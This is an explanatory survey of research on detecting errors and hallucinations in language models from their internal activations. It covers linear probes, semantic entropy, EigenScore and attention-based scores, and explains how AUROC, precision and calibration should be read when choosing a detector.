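# Predicting errors in deployed language models from measurements of their internal states

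## What does it mean to link an internal metric to an error?

A language model answers a question by computing which piece of text is likely to come next, adding that piece, and repeating until the answer is complete. This computation produces a very large number of intermediate values that users don't see. Some of these values differ, on average, between right and wrong answers, and since about 2022 several research groups have used that difference to build error detectors.

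An error here is an output that fails a stated standard of correctness, such as matching the reference answer to a trivia question. A hallucination is an error in which the model states something false or unsupported as fact, though some papers use the word for any error.

### One question, from prompt to answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" To process it, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Short common words usually stay whole, but longer ones may be split. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The list for gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights,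 has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Next the model replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers learned in training. In gpt-oss-120b the vector has 2,880 numbers and passes through 36 layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result to it. At any depth, then, the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum and calls it the residual stream.

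A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at the question mark can contain information about both Connecticut and capitals. The other part processes each token's vector separately.

An activation, often called a "hidden state", is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. Recording the residual stream after every layer of gpt-oss-120b gives 36 activations per token, or 103,680 numbers. A hundred-token text gives more than ten million.

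After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "The", appends it to the text and runs the layers again, repeating these steps until the answer reads "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The token probabilities are part of the model's output, so a metric computed from them counts as output confidence, as does one based on agreement among repeated answers. An internal metric is instead computed from the activations or the attention.

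The usual internal metric is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A developer has the model answer questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The probe then learns to predict the mark from the activation. Orgad and colleagues did this for four models of seven or eight billion parameters on ten datasets. The signal was strong at the end of the question, faded as the answer began, and peaked at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford". Probes can be compared by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. On trivia questions with one of the Mistral models, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer.

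### Early work

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first scored answers using the model's output. They had a model write an answer, showed it the answer again, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as the score. Another experiment used the model's internals. They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, what share of 30 sampled answers would be correct. On new trivia questions, the largest version, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. They note in a footnote that the added output may have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it, a doubt that remains in the field. They also compared two models trained on different data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its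 own successes than the other's, which only partly answers the doubt.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels. They fed each yes-no question to the model twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". Then they searched the activations for a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of the numbers, that gave the two versions confident and opposite scores. They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features of a text behave this way. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was correct on 71.2% of questions, against 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. The method also stayed accurate when they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. These questions badly misled only one model, whose output accuracy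 fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while accuracy from its activations stayed above 80%.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 statements, labelled true or false, on six topics such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from a model's activations on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower, between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, on 245 sentences that the weaker model had written itself rather than sentences prepared for it. It reached 71% at best after they tuned the cut-off on some of those same sentences.

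### From a number to a harm

Harm, in this context, is a loss to a person or organisation that follows from someone acting on an error. A good deal has to happen between a suspicious activation and a loss. Suppose a clerk uses a model to prepare a filing for a Connecticut state office:

1. Internal metric: a probe gives the activation at the end of the clerk's question a high error score.
2. Wrong output: the model names New Haven as the capital.
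3. Failed task: the finished filing carries the wrong address.
4. Decision: the clerk posts it without checking.
5. Harm: the filing arrives late and the client loses a claim.

A strong result at the first step doesn't guarantee one at the last, because any step can fail to lead to the next. The probe may raise a false alarm, the filing may not need the city, or the clerk may already know where the capital is.

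Most studies test only the first link, from internal metric to wrong output. Azaria and Mitchell open their paper with the worry that people will trust a model's confident falsehoods and come to significant harm, but their experiments only test whether a detector can label sentences as true or false. They left to future work a trial comparing people who use an ordinary model with people who use one with the detector attached. The early studies by Kadavath et al., Burns et al. and Orgad et al. also test only the first link. Research on code goes slightly further, because a program that doesn't work is a failed task as well as a wrong output, but in most of these studies no one needed the program for real work.

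It also matters where the inputs came from. Three levels of evidence are worth keeping apart:

- Benchmark: the model works through a fixed set of test items with known answers.
- Simulated use: the inputs are realistic, for example a scripted office job for an AI agent, but there are no users.
- Live traffic: real people send the requests, and the detector runs on whatever arrives.

A study's level of evidence doesn't determine how far it follows the chain from a wrong output to its consequences. A study on live traffic can stop at the first link by only counting wrong outputs, and a simulation can follow an error all the way to a bad decision. "LLMs Know More Than They Show" (Orgad et al.) is benchmark evidence because its questions came from standard test sets with clear reference answers, even though its models could answer at any length to mimic real use. All the accuracy and AUROC figures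 in this section are also benchmark evidence.

### Why look inside at all

The simplest reason to use internal measurements is that they take little extra computation. The model already computes its activations in order to answer, and a probe adds little to that. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds for its probes, against about 4.3 seconds for the whole process. Checking whether repeated answers agree takes far more computation, because the model has to generate those answers. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) compares the two approaches on tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to other software. Its internal method caught a larger share of the bad calls than two methods based on repeated sampling, but the sampling methods were more accurate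 overall and more often right when they flagged a call.

A developer can also read an activation before the model has written anything (a pre-generation signal) and, if it predicts an error, send the question to a stronger model or a person. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a small model's code would be correct. The AUROC was 0.881 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only prompt length.

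Measurements taken while the model is still generating its response can also predict errors, at least in one setting. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on a model's activations 48 tokens into its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated any answer. The probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, the comparison included only 45 wrong answers, and a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did better than the probe. Some of the information that seems to be available only from the activations may therefore be recoverable from the text.

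The most interesting reason, and the least settled, is that an internal metric might catch errors the model states confidently. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, notes that detectors designed to work with any model often miss these. Azaria and Mitchell give a neat illustration. The model they tested assigned "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. Their classifier scored the flat Earth at 0.03 and the round one at 0.62, on a scale where 1 is true. (It also gave 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which is true if one accepts the rare word.)

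Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and let a probe choose among them. On some questions that the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, so the activations held information that the model's usual answer did not use. But when they trained probes to recognise different kinds of error, cases where the model kept giving the same wrong answer were among the hardest to detect, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for cases where the model gave many different answers, which repeated sampling would reveal anyway.

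How much a developer gains from using activations depends on how well errors can already be detected from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured this gain by adding activations to a detector that already used output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, it rose by at most 0.004, because the detector was already nearly perfect without activations. Ordinary customers of a closed model can't use this method because they see only the text.

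### Correlation, prediction and cause

Papers on internal metrics often conflate the claims that a metric correlates with errors, that it predicts errors on new data, and that it reflects what causes them. Each claim needs different evidence.

Correlation is the easiest link to establish, because a classifier with thousands of numbers to work from will find some pattern in almost any collection of answers. Azaria and Mitchell tested this by shuffling their true and false labels at random. Their classifier matched 62.5% of the meaningless labels it was trained on. With the real labels, it matched 86.4%. On topics it had not seen in training it matched 71%, and only this last figure measures prediction.

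Prediction is therefore a matter of degree, because new data can differ slightly or greatly from the training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor only on trivia. It scored 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing passages of prose. Oddly, it scored higher on arithmetic (0.928) than on trivia. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat a simple score based on the output probabilities.

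To show that activations cause an answer, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's answer was Austin, and they traced an intermediate activation pattern that represented Texas. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

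The researchers applied the same approach to a real error. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one he did not write. The researchers found weak activity in features (patterns inside the network) that normally accompany familiar names and known answers, and that hold back the model's default refusal. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This is about as close as the field has come to observing how an error forms, but the evidence comes from selected prompts in a single model. The researchers also report that their tools give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

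A metric that hasn't been tested with an intervention can predict well for the wrong reason. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested the label-free method of Burns and colleagues by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method's accuracy on whether the review was positive dropped to chance, and in many runs the method sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added. They also proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the method's conditions as well as truth does. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes more broadly that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether what it says is true.

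A developer who only wants an alarm needs a metric that predicts errors, whether or not it reflects their cause. The cause matters for steering, which means changing activations during generation to change what the model writes, and for judging whether the alarm will still work on different questions. If a probe has learned to detect hard questions rather than errors, it will do well on any test where the hard questions are the ones the model gets wrong, but it will miss mistakes on easy questions.

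## Which internal quantities are measured, and how?

An internal metric reduces millions of activation values to a single error score. Some metrics learn how to do this from answers already marked right or wrong, while others apply a fixed formula. Metrics also differ in whether they work from one answer or need the model to answer the same question about ten times. These differences account for most of the labeling and computation a metric requires, and they also affect which errors it can catch.

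### The supervised probe

The standard probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights. A model with 4,096 numbers per activation needs 4,096 of them, which is tiny next to the model's own billions of parameters. A developer builds the probe as follows:

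1. Collect answers. The developer gives the model questions that have reference answers and saves what it writes. Orgad and colleagues dropped refusals.
2. Label them. A program can search each answer for the reference text, but it will miss paraphrases, and it may accept a wrong answer whose reasoning mentions the correct one in passing. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, therefore had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* combines a text search with a similarity score, then adds a verdict from a second language model. Its probes learn from the verdict.
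3. Extract the activations. Saving all of them takes a lot of space. The same paper's dataset holds 32 layers × 96 tokens × 4,096 numbers, or about 25 megabytes, for every answer. That makes some 375 gigabytes for 15,000 answers.
4. Split the data. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, used 70% of the answers for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
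5. Fit a probe at each candidate layer and token, and keep the one that does best on the validation answers.
6. Test that probe on the held-out answers.

Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of training answers and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first part is large when the probe is confident and mistaken. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without it, the probe can fit accidents in the data. Some papers code right answers as 1 instead, so a high score from the detector of Bhatnagar and colleagues means that the answer is probably correct.

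A toy example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the developer has three right answers and three wrong ones:

| Answer | First number | Second number | p(error) after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Right | 3 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Right | 5 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Wrong | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | 4 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | 6 | 5 | 0.88 |

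The two numbers together separate the groups, because the first exceeds the second by 1 in every wrong answer and equals it in every right one. Neither is enough alone, since the first overlaps heavily between right and wrong answers and the second takes the same values in both. If training settles on w = (4, −4) and b = −2, every right answer gets a total of −2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.12, and every wrong answer gets +2, which becomes 0.88. A new answer with the activation (5, 4.2) gets 20 − 16.8 − 2 = 1.2, or a 77% chance of error. Each doubling of all the weights would fit these six answers better, so only the penalty keeps the weights finite.

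### Which token and which layer

A probe uses one activation, or an average of several, from the thousands available in an answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the "exact answer tokens", which they define as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct. They located these tokens automatically by prompting a language model with a few examples, an extra step that a deployed detector would have to repeat.

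How much it helps to probe at the exact answer depends on the task. On maths questions with one Mistral model, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 at the exact answer, 0.74 at the last token of the response and 0.72 at the end of the question. On trivia with a Llama 3 model, the gain over the last token was only 0.02. The activation at the end of the question is the same whatever the model goes on to write, so a probe there can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when the model sometimes gives each to the same question.

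The best layer to measure usually comes after the early layers, but its position varies by model. On three natural-language benchmarks, Aiersilan found it between layers 13 and 18 of 32 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and between layers 19 and 25 of 28 for a Qwen model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that the best layer on one benchmark was 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because choosing the next token doesn't require it. This is plausible, but their experiments show only that middle layers score higher.

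Choosing a probe's layer after seeing the test scores inflates its reported performance, and several papers report results this way. Lee and colleagues found that probes averaged 0.952 at the best layer, chosen from the test scores, and 0.941 at the middle layer of each model. They also ranked the layers using only training data and averaged the predictions of the top five, which scored 0.954 and added about 35 seconds of set-up. A developer who uses the middle layer therefore loses about 0.01, at least on that kind of test.

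### The difference between average activations

An even simpler metric needs no fitting. The developer averages the activations of the wrong answers, averages those of the right answers, and subtracts:

δ = μ(wrong) − μ(right), score = δ·h

In the toy example, the averages are (4, 3) and (3, 3), so δ is (1, 0) and the score is the first number. This score correctly ranks six of the nine pairs of a wrong and a right answer, for an AUROC of 0.67, while the trained probe correctly ranks all nine. The two numbers rise and fall together for some reason unrelated to errors. The probe cancels this shared variation by subtracting one number from the other, which the difference of averages can't do because it gives the second number zero weight.

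Lee and colleagues measured how much of a real probe's performance comes from this one direction. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and two sets of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The datasets supplied between 4,135 and 20,000 examples each, with right and wrong answers written in advance. The models only read these answers, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

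| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a strong weight penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Difference of averages plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Difference of averages alone | 0.834 |
| Everything except the difference of averages | 0.499 |

For the last row, they removed the component along δ from every activation, and detection fell to chance. A linear probe would drop to about 0.5 on any dataset after this removal, because right and wrong answers then have the same average activation. A logistic regression trained on two groups with equal averages does best by setting all its weights to zero. In the toy example, removing δ leaves only the second number, which is 1, 3 and 5 in both groups.

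One direction out of roughly 4,000 reached 0.834 alone, and most of the gap between that and 0.952 seems to come from shared variation like that in the toy example. A standard method that corrects for such variation, with an adjustment for noisy estimates, reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. A small neural network, which could have used more complicated patterns, matched the logistic regression to within 0.002 in all nine cases. None of twelve more elaborate designs beat the logistic regression either. Answer length alone reached at most 0.610, so the probes weren't just detecting long answers. The signal was spread across many numbers in the activation. The best 200 gave 0.933, but the top 20 changed with the training data, and only four appeared in all five training rounds.

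Lee and colleagues also tested 25 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the best-layer probe's score rose from 0.865 for the smallest model to 0.979 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

They limit all these claims to prepared pairs of answers. In a small pilot on 817 TruthfulQA examples, they computed δ from prepared answers and applied it to answers that a Qwen model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe tested on prepared answers. The directions for prepared and generated answers were almost perpendicular. The 0.952 therefore can't be taken as an estimate of performance on text the model writes, though the pilot doesn't rule out that a δ computed from generated answers would be useful.

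Some papers score an activation by the cosine of its angle to δ, which ignores the activation's length. This variant scored a perfect 1.0 on a medical benchmark. In *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) attribute that score to the fact that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's answer pairs with access to the reference answer, so δ captured agreement in wording.

### Changes from layer to layer

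Instead of reading one layer, a metric can measure how the activation changes on its way through the model. HalluShift, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu implement it, takes the activation at 60% of the model's depth and again at 85%, and computes

score = 1 − cos(h at 60%, h at 85%)

This is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, DRIFT, keeps more detail. It averages the activations over the answer's tokens at four layers, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six possible pairs of layers, it records the difference between the two averaged vectors, the length of that difference and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers, which go into a logistic regression.

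It isn't clear that the differences help. A linear probe given the four activations could already compute every difference vector, so DRIFT adds only six cosines and six lengths. On a benchmark of freely generated answers, DRIFT scored within 0.004 of a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads a single layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tried joining the layers without taking differences, and concluded that the choice of upper layers accounts for most of the performance.

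Bhatnagar and colleagues use the name DRIFT for an unrelated method. It takes activations from a single middle layer, without measuring change between layers, and passes them through a neural network of 3 to 37 million parameters. The activations come from either the question's tokens alone or the answer's as well. On trivia with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 with the answer, each at its best layer. They report that the method adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to generate one token. That fits their smallest network, but their largest has about 0.5% as many parameters as the Qwen model.

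### Token probabilities

Any internal metric has to compete with scores that need only the output. The most common is the average surprise of the answer's T tokens:

score = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | everything before it)

Papers usually call the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens its perplexity. Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of that average, but both rank answers identically. The average can hide one improbable name among many predictable words, so another option is to use the lowest token probability. A third is P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues in which the model judges whether its own answer is true.

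Orgad and colleagues also applied their exact-answer idea to these baselines. On trivia with the Mistral model, the average token score had an AUROC of 0.60, the lowest score had 0.63, and the lowest score within the exact answer had 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the probe. Using the lowest score within the exact answer therefore closed more than half of the 0.25 gap between the probe and the usual baseline, the average score. On maths with a Llama 3 model, the gap was smaller, with 0.89 for the baseline and 0.95 for the probe. A study will overstate what activations add if it applies its probe to the best token but computes its baseline over the whole response.

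### Repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time, most of those answers must be wrong. The crudest way to measure this is to compare the wording of several answers, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as a disagreement. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and put two in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by another language model. They then compute

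H = −Σ p log p

where p is each cluster's probability. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in the cluster. Suppose that out of ten answers about Connecticut's capital, seven say Hartford, two New Haven and one Bridgeport. Then H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80, using natural logarithms. Ten matching answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30.

Semantic entropy is a form of output confidence because it uses only what the model writes. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a supervised probe. That probe read the final hidden state, so its score may understate what probes can do. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help with consistent ones. If all ten answers are New Haven, H is 0 even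 if that is wrong, and sampling more answers doesn't fix the problem. The clustering can also go wrong, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure disagreement in the activations. They sample K = 10 answers and take the middle-layer activation at the last token of each. From these they build a K × K table, Σ, of how strongly each pair of activations varies together. The score is

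EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

where det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix and α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite. Two answers are enough to show how it works. If each activation has variance 1 and they have correlation c, the determinant is about 1 − c². Two unrelated answers give a score near 0, while two identical ones leave only the contribution of α and give about −3.1. A higher score therefore means more spread and a greater suspicion of error.

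When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered questions about a conversation, EigenScore reached 0.804, compared with 0.748 for overlap in wording and 0.641 for perplexity. On trivia, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better (0.836 against 0.827). To catch errors that the model repeats confidently, Chen and colleagues also cut off extreme activation values before computing the score, but this accounts for only 0.011 of the 0.804.

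EigenScore did much worse in Aiersilan's tests, with AUROCs between 0.433 and 0.529. Each question came with one prepared right answer and one prepared wrong answer, but EigenScore used newly generated answers instead of the prepared ones. Its score therefore depended only on the question and couldn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Aiersilan also gives this explanation and doesn't treat the result as a failure of the method.

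Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sample several answers only during training. For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low. Then they train a logistic regression to predict that label from the activation of a single answer, or from that of the last token of the question. They don't need to know whether any answer is correct.

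For short answers, these probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest values came from a biomedical set with many yes-no questions. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes could score well there just by recognising the question type, since yes-no questions have few possible answers. A more convincing test added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages. On familiar datasets, the probes predicted actual errors about as well as probes trained on correctness labels, but not as well as sampling ten answers did.

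### Attention

At each token, every attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) describes two measures of this division. The lookback ratio is the share of weight that goes to earlier tokens. The entropy of the weights p, −Σ p log p, is low when a few tokens receive most of the weight.

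It isn't obvious whether concentrated or spread-out attention should count as a warning. *What are Models Thinking about?* suggests that overly concentrated attention might lead to hallucination, while Aiersilan treats spread-out attention as the bad sign. Aiersilan's measure worked well when the prompt included a passage with the evidence, with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 at the first layer. On the other datasets, its AUROCs ranged from 0.489 to 0.774, even at the best of three layers.

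A supervised method doesn't have to assume a direction. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each head's weights as a network linking the tokens. For each token i they compute

λ(i) = average weight that token i receives − weight that token i gives itself

where the average runs over token i and all later tokens. These values are the eigenvalues of a matrix that mathematicians use to study how things flow through networks. Normally eigenvalues take some work to compute, but here they lie on the matrix's diagonal. The method keeps the largest values from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression.

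Binkowski and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.889 on trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B. An older attention score, which sums over all heads and uses no labels, got 0.532, barely above guessing. When they trained a classifier on the older score's values for each head separately, the AUROC rose to 0.842. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which heads matter, and less from the new formula.

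Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, look for useful heads without labels. They noticed that a few heads usually give a lot of weight to the token just before the current one, and that this weight drops at some errors. Asked what King Henry holds in a portrait, a model wrongly mentioned a falcon, and the weight fell sharply at that word. Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the previous token. It then computes a confidence c for each token in turn:

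c(i) = α·p(i) + (1 − α)·a(i)·c(i − 1)

Here p(i) is the token's probability and a(i) is the weight on the previous token. If α is 0.2, the token's probability is 0.9 and the previous confidence is 0.8, then a weight of 0.6 gives a confidence c of 0.56, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.24. The final score is the average of −log c over the answer, taken from the middle layer where that average is highest.

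RAUQ partly measures output confidence, and at α = 1 it becomes perplexity. Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.2 for base models but to 0.9 for instruction-tuned models, where they also replace the token's probability with an entropy score. The output therefore supplies most of the score for the instruction-tuned models that people chat with. The errors RAUQ missed were mostly common misconceptions, so it seems to fail on some of the same errors as semantic entropy.

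### What each metric costs to run

| Metric | What it reads | Needs answers marked right or wrong? | Extra answers per question in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, usually from one layer | Yes | None |
| Difference of averages | Activations from one layer | Yes | None |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT | Activations from four layers | Yes | None |
| Token probabilities | Output | No | None |
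| Semantic entropy | Output | No | About 10 |
| EigenScore | Activations from every sampled answer | No | About 10 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations from one layer | No | None |
| Attention eigenvalues | Attention weights from all heads | Yes | None |
| RAUQ | Attention weights and output | No | None |

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed several of these on one high-end graphics processor. Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 1.16 seconds to answer without a detector, 1.17 seconds with RAUQ and 6.40 seconds with semantic entropy. Single-answer methods can also differ a lot in speed. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a classifier on token probabilities added 2.1 milliseconds, their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 111 milliseconds, and their own DRIFT 1.2 seconds.

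## How is the strength of the link measured?

Most studies in this field report a single number, the AUROC. But someone who wants to run a detector needs to know how many errors it will catch, how many correct answers it will flag, and whether a score that takes less compute would work as well. A hypothetical detector can show how these questions differ.

### One detector at two thresholds

Suppose a probe scores every answer, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, with the curve for wrong answers centered 1.81 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen wrong answer then outscores a randomly chosen right one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90.

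The operator picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of right answers gives a false-positive rate of 10% and a recall of 70%. Raising the threshold to 2.33 standard deviations cuts the false-positive rate to 1% but also cuts recall to 30%.

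The operator's workload also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. For 10,000 answers, the results are:

| Wrong answers | False-positive rate | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 10% | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| 500 (5%) | 1% | 150 | 95 | 61% |
| 100 (1%) | 10% | 70 | 990 | 6.6% |
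| 100 (1%) | 1% | 30 | 99 | 23% |

In the third row, a reviewer has to read about 15 flagged answers to find one error. The stricter threshold cuts that to about four but leaves 70 of the 100 errors unflagged.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because errors are common in them. In the test set of *Grounding Probes* (2026), 34.9% of answers contain hallucinations. At that base rate, the invented detector would have 79% precision at the lenient threshold. The rates of 5% and 1% are illustrations too, since none of the studies in this section measured a base rate on live traffic.

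The AUROC, which is 0.90 in every row of the table, is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing it: it needs no threshold and works even when one class is much rarer than the other. Those are good reasons for a researcher comparing detectors, but an operator has to choose a threshold, and most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when errors are rare but hard to compare across datasets because it changes with the base rate.

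Some real detectors perform much like the invented one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes on long answers had AUROCs near or above 0.9 in several settings, and at a 10% false-positive rate they found at most about 70% of the hallucinated entities.

Some monitors catch fewer targets than their AUROC suggests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that used activations and visible text to recognise high-stakes requests rather than model errors. If the scores for targets and non-targets followed normal curves of equal width, the monitor's AUROC of 0.957 would mean it caught 87% of targets at a 10% false-positive rate and 78% at 5%. With thresholds set for those rates, it caught 74% and 64%. Part of the shortfall may come from the safety margin Gao used when setting the thresholds.

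Precision also depends on how difficult the harmless cases are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector's precision was 7.6%. Precision was 11.7% when all the non-attacks were ordinary cases and 3.9% when they were all difficult ones.

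### Rank correlation, calibration and withheld answers

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values in two lists with their ranks and measures how closely the ranks agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it to check whether a probe worked well only on tasks the model was already good at. Across 25 tasks, the correlations between the probe's AUROC and the model's accuracy were at most 0.31 in absolute value and not statistically significant.

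The rank correlation between a detector's score and error depends on how common errors are, even when the detector itself stays the same. For the invented detector, it is 0.69 if half the answers are wrong, 0.30 if 5% are wrong and 0.14 if 1% are wrong, so operators can mostly ignore this measure.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of errors. Suppose a developer trains the invented probe on a dataset where half the answers are wrong. An answer at the lenient threshold then gets an error probability of 66%. If only 5% of answers are wrong in use, the true probability is about 9%, and at a base rate of 1% it is about 2%. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the answers, which stays the same. If only the base rate has changed, the developer can correct the probabilities for a 5% base rate by adding log(0.05/0.95),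 or −2.94, to the constant b in the probe's formula.

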